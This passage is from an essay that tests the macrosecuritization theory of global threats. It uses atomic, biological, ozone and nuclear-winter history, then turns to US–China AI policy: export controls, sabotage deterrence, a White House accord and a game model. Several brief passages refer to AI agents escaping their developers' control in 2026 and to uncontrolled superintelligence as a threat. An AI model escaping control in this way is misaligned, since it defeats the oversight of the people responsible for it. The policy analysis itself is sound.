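- Without the veto, that majority could vote to punish the Soviet Union.

Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk first. If the Americans destroyed their bombs before inspections began, they couldn't be sure that the Soviets weren't building one in secret. The Soviets would have to open their country and stop their own programme first, relying on an American promise to disarm later. Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose name was on the earlier report, thought Baruch's attack on the veto was pointless as well as provocative, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still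 block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Sears's theory fits the American side of this story well but the Soviet side less neatly. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work. Its forum summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, Stalin had no fear for humanity to weigh against his fear of the United States.

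He had some excuse, because the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, enough to devastate several cities but far too few to end civilization. The scientists were warning about arsenals that didn't yet exist. By the time those arsenals existed, armies, alliances and budgets depended on them. The forum summary calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while its dangers are unclear and hard to change once they are clear.

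### Why the scientists lost influence

The American government had needed the physicists to build the bomb, but could decide how to use it without their agreement. Secrecy also kept them from taking their case to the public or Congress until the war ended. The physicists also disagreed among themselves. The same month that the Chicago committee warned against a surprise attack, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

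Once the atomic scientists could speak openly, they organized quickly and helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. The law Congress passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. But the public had learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that February, and the law also imposed secrecy so strict that even Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost access to American research. Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States in the UN talks on controlling atomic energy, relied mainly on businessmen for advice. Oppenheimer disliked his approach and declined to become his chief scientific adviser.

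The scientists therefore had the most influence over a question that Congress could settle and the least over one that required Truman and Stalin to agree. Better public relations would have done little to change this, because the campaigners of 1946 already had access to newspapers, senators and the State Department but had no way to reach Stalin, who had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

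### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use biological weapons, but they could still make and store them. In 1968 Britain proposed banning the possession of biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies found more useful. The Soviet Union insisted for more than two years on handling the two together.

On 25 November 1969, without waiting for a treaty, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. In public he warned that such weapons could cause global epidemics, but his government acted mostly for national reasons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could already deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that he would use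 them to answer a biological attack. Officials also worried that the American programme would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore lost little by giving up biological weapons, and doing so made them less attractive to countries without nuclear arsenals.

In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The United States accepted this partly because it was already getting rid of its own biological weapons and would lose nothing by signing.

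Soviet officials seem to have doubted that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they expanded their own programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. Belfield describes the Soviet programme as the largest ever, and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. He therefore asks whether Sears should have counted the convention as a success at all.

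The convention did achieve something. The United States destroyed a real stockpile, almost every country has since joined, and no government openly claims a right to such weapons. But one of the two most important members only pretended to recognize a common threat and act on it, so the convention was not a great-power success in that sense.

### The ozone layer and nuclear winter

Sears's list also includes two dangers from the 1980s. Industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Researchers calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, an effect they called nuclear winter.

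| Danger | What governments did | What restraint cost the great powers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1942–1946 | Negotiated but agreed on nothing | The United States would have lost a monopoly and the Soviet Union its chance to catch up | An arms race |
| Biological weapons, 1968–1972 | Banned possession without inspections | Little for the United States, which had nuclear weapons | The United States disarmed, and the Soviet Union cheated |
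| Ozone loss, 1985–1987 | Agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs, and later to end it | Moderate, since companies were developing substitutes | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
| Nuclear winter, 1983–1987 | Signed no treaty on it, but declared in 1985 that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Little, since both sides had far more warheads than they needed | The world's arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 |

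The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the clearest success in the table, but governments achieved it mostly through ordinary regulation. They set timetables, gave poorer countries extra time and, later, money, and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. American officials calculated that the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs. The protocol may not count as securitization under the stricter definition, which requires a break with normal politics.

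The nuclear winter case has the opposite problem, since the danger was extraordinary but it is hard to trace any measure to that danger. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him, and it probably helped, but he also had a failing economy and a costly arms race to worry about. The remaining arsenals are still very dangerous. Uchaev and Kvartalnov cite an estimate that a full-scale war between Russia and the United States would kill five billion people within two years from starvation alone.

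### Does the definition build in the conclusion?

Sears counts a case as a macrosecuritization failure only if states did too little to reduce the danger, so such failures leave humanity in danger by definition. His main claim is that states do too little because the national framing prevails. This could turn out to be false, since a government might think only of its own security and still accept effective limits, or fear for all humanity and still do nothing.

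The definition is harder to apply. If an analyst infers from the arms race that the national framing prevailed, the theory can never be wrong, so the analyst needs evidence of what leaders thought before the outcome was settled. Such evidence exists for atomic energy. Roosevelt and Churchill chose secrecy over Bohr's proposal almost two years before Baruch spoke, and Truman's letter about the gun dates from the middle of the negotiations. The Soviet record is thinner, and analysts may be tempted to infer what Soviet leaders thought from the bomb of 1949.

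The word "enough" in the definition also sets a very high standard. The Biological Weapons Convention didn't do enough to neutralize the danger while the Soviet programme was growing, and the cuts after the nuclear winter research left arsenals that could still cause a nuclear winter. Under a strict reading, both would be failures, and the ozone treaty would be almost the only success. An analyst who reads the definition more loosely can count both as successes, but then has to explain how much is enough and why the modest early agreements on climate change don't qualify.

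Success may also have costs that the definition leaves out. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, observe that Sears largely saw security as attainable and desirable. The 1946 plan would have given one international body control over the world's uranium, and its members could have misused that power. Sears himself had doubts about who would speak for humanity and, according to Belfield, asked who gets to define "humanity" and for what ends.

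### Few cases and too many explanations

Three detailed cases aren't many for a theory with three conditions. Even if each condition could take only two values, there would be eight possible combinations, and three cases would leave most of them unobserved. Sears widened the comparison to ten cases, but four concern nuclear weapons (international control, proliferation, nuclear winter and prohibition) and two concern the climate, which leaves about six separate subjects. The great powers were also largely the same throughout, and their behaviour in one case affected the next. For example, officials who negotiated in 1971 remembered what had happened in 1946.

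The comparison also can't show which condition mattered most, because the conditions changed together. In 1946 the distribution of power was shifting, the atomic bomb had strong supporters in Washington, and neither leader was convinced that humanity was in danger. By 1969 the superpowers were roughly equal in power, and the American biological weapons programme had few powerful defenders.

It also can't rule out a simpler explanation, that great powers give up what they don't much want. The atomic bomb was by far the most powerful weapon in existence, while germ weapons were unreliable and CFCs had substitutes. Belfield suggests anti-ballistic missile control as another example of cooperation, and it fits this pattern too. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences that were expensive, probably wouldn't have worked well and would have encouraged each side to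 build more missiles.

The simpler explanation does not easily account for the Soviet germ programme. The Soviet Union had as many reasons as the United States to think biological weapons unnecessary, including a huge nuclear arsenal, but it spent heavily on them for almost two decades. How much a government wants a weapon depends partly on what it believes about its rival. This supports Sears's decision to include leaders' beliefs, although it doesn't show that beliefs about humanity determined the outcome.

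The biological case also suggests that Sears drew too sharp a contrast between the two framings. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons because he thought the United States would be safer without them. Lewis-Jones goes further and argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states present it as part of their own national interest. On this view, campaigners should look for limits that each government would want even if it cared about nobody else, rather than try to make leaders care less about the nation.

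The same case shows a weakness in that otherwise sensible advice. The United States disarmed out of national interest, but Soviet officials calculated their country's interest differently and cheated, since nobody could check what they were doing. An agreement that serves only one side's interests needs inspections or some other way to hold the other side to it. Negotiators in 1946 wanted so much control that they couldn't agree on it, and those in 1972 left such measures out.

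### Why leaders learn to live with a danger

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, instead trace the failures to how sovereign states think about time. They argue that a world of separate states competing without end makes sense only if people assume that the future is open-ended. If humanity might end, everyone shares a fate, and it becomes hard to justify letting each state decide for itself.

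In their 2023 article, they support this with older history. Expectations of the end of the world helped justify empires from Byzantium to Charlemagne's, and the rulers of absolutist France and early modern England banned apocalyptic prophecies. A president who hears that nuclear weapons could end civilization therefore faces an idea that undermines the system he works in. He can accept it and try to limit sovereignty, as the American planners did in 1946. More often, they argue, leaders "eternalize" the threat, meaning they come to see it as compatible with humanity's indefinite survival. They may deny that a nuclear war would be so bad, or trust in a technical solution such as Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

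Uchaev and Kvartalnov can explain inaction where there is little rivalry, which Sears cannot. They examine the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, when the Cold War was ending and the great powers had less to fear from each other than they had for decades. Governments adopted a framework convention with no binding cuts in emissions, even though those years should have been a good time to agree on strict limits if rivalry were the main obstacle. But a more ordinary explanation is that cutting fossil fuels would have been expensive and the American government didn't want to pay.

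The ozone treaty is evidence against Uchaev and Kvartalnov's theory. The same states, in the same period, accepted that a product of modern industry could do lasting damage to the planet, and they phased it out without giving up their sovereignty. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that ozone loss never seemed to threaten humanity's existence, but then their theory applies to very few dangers. Their view that Reagan had come to accept nuclear weapons is also doubtful, since he wanted a missile shield because he didn't think the world could rely on nuclear deterrence forever.

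*The Birth of Nuclear Eternity* argues that people have not always regarded nuclear weapons as "here to stay", and that this attitude took hold at a particular time. An attitude that formed after 1946 can't explain why that year's talks failed, though it could help explain why nobody seriously revived them.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) gives a more practical reason why leaders tolerate such dangers. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, but that a war would be much worse if deterrence failed. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year, independent of earlier years. The chance of at least one war in n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% over a four-year presidential term and 63% over a century. Each president can reasonably hope to leave office before a war starts.

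Voters put little pressure on governments to behave differently. The author's forum summary describes surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about. People can hold either attitude without a theory of sovereignty or fear of a rival.

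### AI and the limits of the nuclear comparison

Sears counted AI among the threats on which the great powers had not agreed, because governments had mostly treated it as a source of national power. Events since his death, such as Trump's talk of winning, have largely supported his view, although Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI risks. His three conditions also suggested that agreement would fail, because China was catching up, the companies with the most to gain were rich and well connected, and few leaders seemed to regard AI as a danger to everyone.

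The history of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to some parts of the AI problem. In 1946 every delegate knew what an atomic bomb could do, because two cities had been destroyed. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so governments still disagree about whether one can exist. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons programmes and could have ordered them to stop, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell hospitals and banks the same systems that officials may want to restrict. A ban on nuclear weapons would not raise prices for consumers, but strict limits on AI could.

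The planners of 1946 concentrated on controlling uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it or something similarly scarce. Advanced chips are also scarce and come from a few factories, so an authority could in principle keep track of them. But a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied, so controlling chips would do little about models that had already escaped or leaked.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is how the catastrophe would happen. An atomic bomb destroys a city when someone decides to use it, and deterrence works by giving that person a reason not to. An AI system that escapes its developers' control has no cities to lose, and threatening to retaliate against its makers would not stop it. This should make cooperation easier, because neither side gains from an accident. But a government can also keep building an AI system in the sincere belief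 that it will never do any harm, which it could not believe about a bomb.

Many researchers also expect the danger from AI to develop differently over time from the danger of nuclear war. The forum summary uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "state risk" for nuclear war, because the risk accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligence is often seen as what he calls a "transition risk", which ends once people have learned to control it. If that is right, a temporary agreement on restraint could be enough.

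The summary casts doubt on this, citing an argument by Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung that making AI safe may be less like curing polio than like curing all disease. Each new generation of systems might bring a small risk and a large profit, and stopping would never look urgent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, compare this to companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows how many rungs there are. The comparison assumes that there is a fatal rung, which sceptics dispute. A government that accepted the assumption might still climb one more rung, for much the same reason that presidents have kept their nuclear arsenals.

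## What emergency measures the framings have produced

During the Second World War, the American government treated building the atomic bomb as an emergency. It gave about three thousand people in rural Tennessee a few weeks to leave their homes, built a secret town on the land, and hid the spending so well that few members of Congress knew what they were funding. No government has openly done anything like this for AI, although some people have proposed measures about as drastic.

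One test of an emergency measure is whether it suspends ordinary rules on trade, budgets, secrecy, property or law. This is stricter than asking whether the measure is "outside normal politics", which is too vague for comparing such different policies. Measures that would meet the test include banning sales that the government used to allow, spending money that no legislature had approved, classifying research that companies would normally publish, and seizing a laboratory. What counts as ordinary depends on the country's earlier practice.

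The word "security" in a policy is weak evidence that the policy is an emergency measure. On its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, lists investigations into whether various imports harm national security, including timber, trucks and copper as well as semiconductors and drones.

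| Measure | Framing behind it | Ordinary rules it suspends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed: Manhattan-style project for AGI (2024) | National | Budgets and property, in part | Congress has not created one |
| Proposed: deterrence by sabotage (2025) | National, with some fear of lost control | Law and secrecy | No government has announced it as policy |
| Proposed: international halt | Humanity | Trade, property and law | No great power has adopted it |
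| United States: chip export controls (2022) | National | Trade | In force, after many changes |
| United States: Genesis Mission (2025) | National | None | Under way |
| United States: case-by-case sales of H200 chips (January 2026) | National | None, since it reopens some trade | Many approvals, unclear deliveries |
| United States: White House Accord (September 2026) | Elements of both | None | Voluntary |
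| United States: Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | National | None | Preparing a report |
| United States: limits on overseas data centres (November 2026) | National | Trade | In force |
| China: chip self-reliance | National | Trade and property, in part | Under way |
| China: rules for AI services | Neither, since they protect the Party's rule | None by Chinese standards | In force |

### A second Manhattan Project

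In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted the government to offer AI, cloud and data centre companies large multi-year contracts. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, under a Korean War-era law that lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. A hospital that needed the same electrical transformers as an AI data centre would then wait longer for them.

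This plan was milder than its name suggests, because Congress would have voted on the money in public and the companies would have kept their laboratories. Priority ratings are also an established power, but the Pentagon reserves the highest one for a few programmes such as nuclear missiles, so giving it to a whole commercial industry would have been a real change.

The comparison with 1942 is also flawed because no private company would have paid for an atomic bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP and write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way with corporate money. If so, a government could add mostly secrecy, control and first claim on scarce equipment. A state project would probably have to break ordinary rules to add much to what companies already do.

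President Trump used the same comparison in November 2025, when he ordered the Genesis Mission and likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI for science. It is a large research programme of a fairly familiar kind, which relies on money that Congress appropriates and on agreements with willing companies.

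### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that feared a Manhattan-style project might try to wreck it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors want to make that fear useful. (Schmidt, a former head of Google, also chaired the national security commission whose text referred to China 696 times.) Hendrycks and colleagues reason as follows:

1. A state that built and controlled superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival. A state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone too.
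2. Other states therefore have a reason to stop such a project, whichever outcome they expect.
3. They also have the means, from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Since each state knows this, none tries to get far ahead.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position but need to work to maintain it. It recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres far from cities, and make them transparent enough for rivals to see what is happening inside.

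The scheme doesn't require governments to agree about the danger. A government that fears Chinese domination and one that fears runaway AI could threaten the same project for different reasons. The scheme also requires less trust than a treaty.

MAIM's main weakness is that a state has to act before the dangerous system exists, whereas under nuclear deterrence it retaliates after an attack it can detect. There is also no agreed threshold for acting. Suppose a government watches 100 large foreign AI projects, five of which are bids for dominance. Its intelligence services correctly flag four of the five, but they also wrongly flag about one in ten of the other 95. If the government attacked every flagged project, about 70% of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

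Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined country. Unlike the destruction of a city, it can be reversed, since a company can restart a training run from a saved copy. The company could also move its computers underground. A state that expects sabotage has strong reason to hide its work, which would reduce the transparency that the scheme needs. A failed covert operation could also lead to war if a state then resorts to missiles.

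Defenders can point to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that had damaged Iranian centrifuges and set back part of Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines and later enriched far more uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A president might choose differently about superintelligence, but Chinese planners could reasonably doubt that the United States would carry out the threat.

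A peacetime attack on another country's data centres would break with ordinary rules more clearly than any other measure in the table. States already sabotage each other secretly, but an open threat to do so that both sides treated as a normal part of their relationship would be new.

### A worldwide halt

An international halt would also require extraordinary powers. Governments would have to stop companies from doing work that is now legal, track advanced chips, let foreign inspectors into data centres, and decide what to do about a country that refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns against superintelligence, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

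At that point the halt looks a lot like MAIM, with the same targets and perhaps the same weapons. But the parties to a halt would have agreed on the limit beforehand and set up a way to check it, whereas under MAIM each state decides alone when a rival has gone too far. A halt would therefore probably lead to fewer mistaken attacks, but it would be much harder to start because it needs the consent of the states it restrains.

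### From an "act of war" to a form

The American chip controls of 7 October 2022 broke with earlier practice by applying to all of China, not just to military buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that they covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and items for supercomputers and chip factories. The rules also applied to some foreign-made products that depended on American technology, and barred American citizens from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

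Other governments also accepted at least part of the argument. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's most advanced chip-making equipment, introduced export restrictions of their own. American pressure contributed to these decisions, so they don't prove that either government saw a threat to its survival. Even so, the chip export controls come closer to a completed securitization than any other measure on AI.

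Congress had already given officials the necessary powers through ordinary legislation, so they had no need to declare an emergency. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department change export rules without first seeking public comment. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the department can also block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress.

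The industry expert who saw the 2022 rules as close to an act of war was probably right about how new they were, but within four years the controls had become a field of administrative law, with specialist lawyers and paperwork. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to much of the world, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. A year later, officials issued guidance that chips sent to the foreign branches of Chinese companies also need licences (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). In the notice of a January 2026 rule, officials estimated that applicants would need 29.7 minutes to fill in the licence form.

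### Selling chips to a rival

That January rule is hard to reconcile with the national framing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. Sellers have to show that American customers face no delays, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that the Chinese buyer screens remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

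The government also planned to make money from the trade. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for testing.

US officials say that selling advanced chips to China improves security, though it seems reckless to supply a rival whose AI is framed as a threat to the nation's survival. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling Nvidia's H200 chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters also argue that Chinese programmers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to help its Chinese competitors, and that the sales fund better American chips.

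Selling chips to a rival makes sense in a long commercial competition, but much less if the first country to build superintelligence wins for good, perhaps within a few years. The rival gets the chips now, while the benefits to American industry build up slowly. Limiting sales to older chips helps only partly, because a company with enough electricity can make up for some of the H200's one-generation lag behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips by using more H200s.

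Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* describes records that a congressional committee released in November 2026. They show that American chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that officials approved 879,868, about a quarter. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, 272,000 of these chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted whether the department that approved the sales had carried out any serious security review.

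Nobody has published how many of the approved chips have reached China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there. Beijing also had doubts about the trade. In January, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted David Sacks's claim that China was "rejecting" the chip. A government desperate to develop advanced AI as fast as possible would probably take every good chip it could get. Beijing may care more about building a Chinese supply, even if that slows its progress for a while.

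Trump doesn't seem to regard a rival's AI as a threat to survival, which is probably the best explanation for the sales. The tariff is consistent with this, since a government that believed a product could end the nation would be unlikely to allow its sale in return for a quarter of the price. But other American officials are more worried. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* quotes the department as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The department had resisted it for some time.

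CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The rule quickly led Samsung and TSMC, the big Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, to pause some shipments to Chinese customers, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips.

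On the day officials announced the rule, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips. He also played down the split in his cabinet, where he said one secretary wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", according to Asianet Newsable.

### An accord and a task force

The American government has been much gentler with its own companies. On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, technology executives signed an accord at the White House. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment to self-policing, which Trump called "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Banks and airlines have to follow legal rules on such matters, but no law punishes the technology executives if they break their promise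 to be careful.

The accord deals partly with the danger that the humanity framing describes, since an auditor could detect a system that its makers don't control. But it suspends no rules, and it isn't even regulation, which people usually call for when they describe something as a risk.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services with its own law and budget, but the new body is a White House task force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. It will also consult consumers and religious organizations,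 according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Putting the intelligence director in charge suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security issue, but the task force's instructions are more important. The task force was told to find ways to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", meaning without new powers. Its report could still recommend something stronger, but governments don't usually respond to an emergency by first studying what the current rules allow.

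### What China has done

China's main measure is its effort to make its own chips. China set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the American export controls, and added a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The controls made the effort more urgent, but state investment on this scale is ordinary industrial policy in China.

China's orders to buy domestic chips are closer to extraordinary measures. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. These orders limit what private companies may buy and leave them with worse equipment, at least for now. Beijing still objects to the American restrictions, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports its complaint about bills in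 Congress that would tighten them. Both governments were thus restricting Chinese purchases of American chips, each for its own security.

China's rules for AI services have a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies that offer text or image generators to the Chinese public have had to respect "core socialist values", and many have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt systems that the public can't use, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and keep it private without breaking them. They extend earlier Chinese internet controls, so they look much more like normal government than an emergency measure.

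### Rules removed in the name of security

Abiri argues that the most important effect of security language has been to weaken regulation. In his account, officials and companies have come to believe that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any safeguard could. For that to be true, he says, three assumptions have to hold:

- Durable lead: moving faster gives the country an advantage that lasts.
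- Low drag: deregulation makes companies significantly faster.
- Net strategic benefit: the country ends up safer overall, despite the risks that the rules would have reduced.

Abiri argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is weak evidence, because the figures date from early 2024 to early 2025 and come from a ranking in which users vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Two systems can be close on everyday questions but far apart on difficult research. Even so, Sacks estimated a lead of a few months, which is hardly durable, so Abiri's conclusion may still be right.

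He overstates the case against the second assumption when he claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", because subsidies had a lot to do with the success of both. He also cites a more convincing review, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That undermines the claim that regulation would cripple an industry, but it doesn't show that regulation makes companies faster.

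Abiri is most persuasive on the third assumption. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen endangers the country that built it, even if that country is winning the race. He wants to keep measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders, testing powerful models and making companies liable for harm, and a government that cared only about its own citizens would have good reasons for all of them.

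Clayton gave the clearest reply when he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He said coming second would increase the risks, especially those from adversaries, while "being first will better enable us to address those risks". Trump adds that police and prosecutors can deal with people who misuse the technology.

The reply is partly persuasive against rules that slow research. If the American lead is six months, a rule that delayed training by two months would use up a third of it. But a test before release need not delay the next model, because the company can train it while testers examine the current one. Liability and DNA screening also take little of researchers' time. And prosecuting someone afterward is a poor substitute for preventing a crime that could start a pandemic.

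In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) see a similar problem in the armed forces. They argue that companies use the supposed race with China to win acceptance for unreliable military AI, which an enemy could exploit. They contrast this with the Cold War, when Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, wanted society to decide how much risk from technology to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

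That contrast is too favourable to the Cold War, because Starr's limit applied to power stations and the weapons plants were often less careful. In 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, partly to learn how to detect Soviet plants. The example weakens Khlaaf and West's historical account but supports their main argument, since it shows a government exposing its own people to danger to keep up with a rival.

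In the United States, framing AI as a security threat has so far done more to prevent AI rules than to remove them. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements for developers, but there were few other federal safety rules to abolish, and the proposed ban on state laws failed. Some lawmakers are now trying to add rules. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a draft bill from a Democrat and a Republican that would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

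Abiri's argument also leaves out export controls. The same administration that resisted new rules for American laboratories added licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. The national framing has increased regulation of foreign customers while holding it back for American companies. If governments exempt AI from the testing they require of other dangerous products because of a race with China, that is also a departure from normal politics, even without a declared emergency.

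### How far policy has moved

The national framing has clearly changed trade. The 2022 export controls ended an established practice, won some support abroad and outlasted a change of president. The framing has affected other kinds of ordinary rules much less. American companies still own the leading systems, sell them to the public and fund them mostly with private money. A secret government project wouldn't show up in this record, though one large enough to compete with these companies would be hard to hide.

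The humanity framing has produced no binding emergency measure in either country. The White House Accord responds to some of the concerns behind it, but the people the accord is supposed to restrain can ignore it. The framing may need more time, since most of the incidents that alarmed politicians happened in 2026, but the measures closest to becoming law at the end of that year were about China.

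Three bills in the US Congress proposed tighter export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As introduced, it would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences before they took effect. A House committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 2. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry location tracking or something similar, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chip-making equipment.

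This reverses the usual pattern of securitization, in which a leader warns of a threat and asks the legislature for more freedom to act. Here many legislators are more alarmed than the president and want to limit his freedom to sell. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the three bills into the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

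## Cooperation and deadlock between the United States and China

While Congress was preparing to restrict China's access to chips, the Trump administration was negotiating with Beijing about AI accidents. Leaders of both governments say that AI needs watching, but neither has agreed to build it more slowly. A simple model shows how two sensible governments can reach this deadlock, and which beliefs would have to change before they could agree on limits.

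### A model of two rivals

This illustrative model uses made-up numbers. Two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back, and neither knows what the other will choose.

- W is what a state gains by leading.
- B is what a state loses if its rival leads.
- C is the cost to each state of a catastrophe that hits both, such as an AI system that nobody controls. Its probability is p₁ if one state races and p₂ if both do.

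If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that races alone takes the lead but risks catastrophe, so it scores W − p₁C. Its rival scores −B − p₁C, because a catastrophe would also harm the country that held back. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and scores (W − B)/2 − p₂C.

The table gives one state's score in each situation when W is 10 and C is 100.

| | Low risk: p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10, B = 10 | High risk: p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.35, B = 10 | High risk and more fear of the rival: B = 40 |
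|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Its rival races alone | −15 | −30 | −60 |
| Both race | −10 | −35 | −50 |

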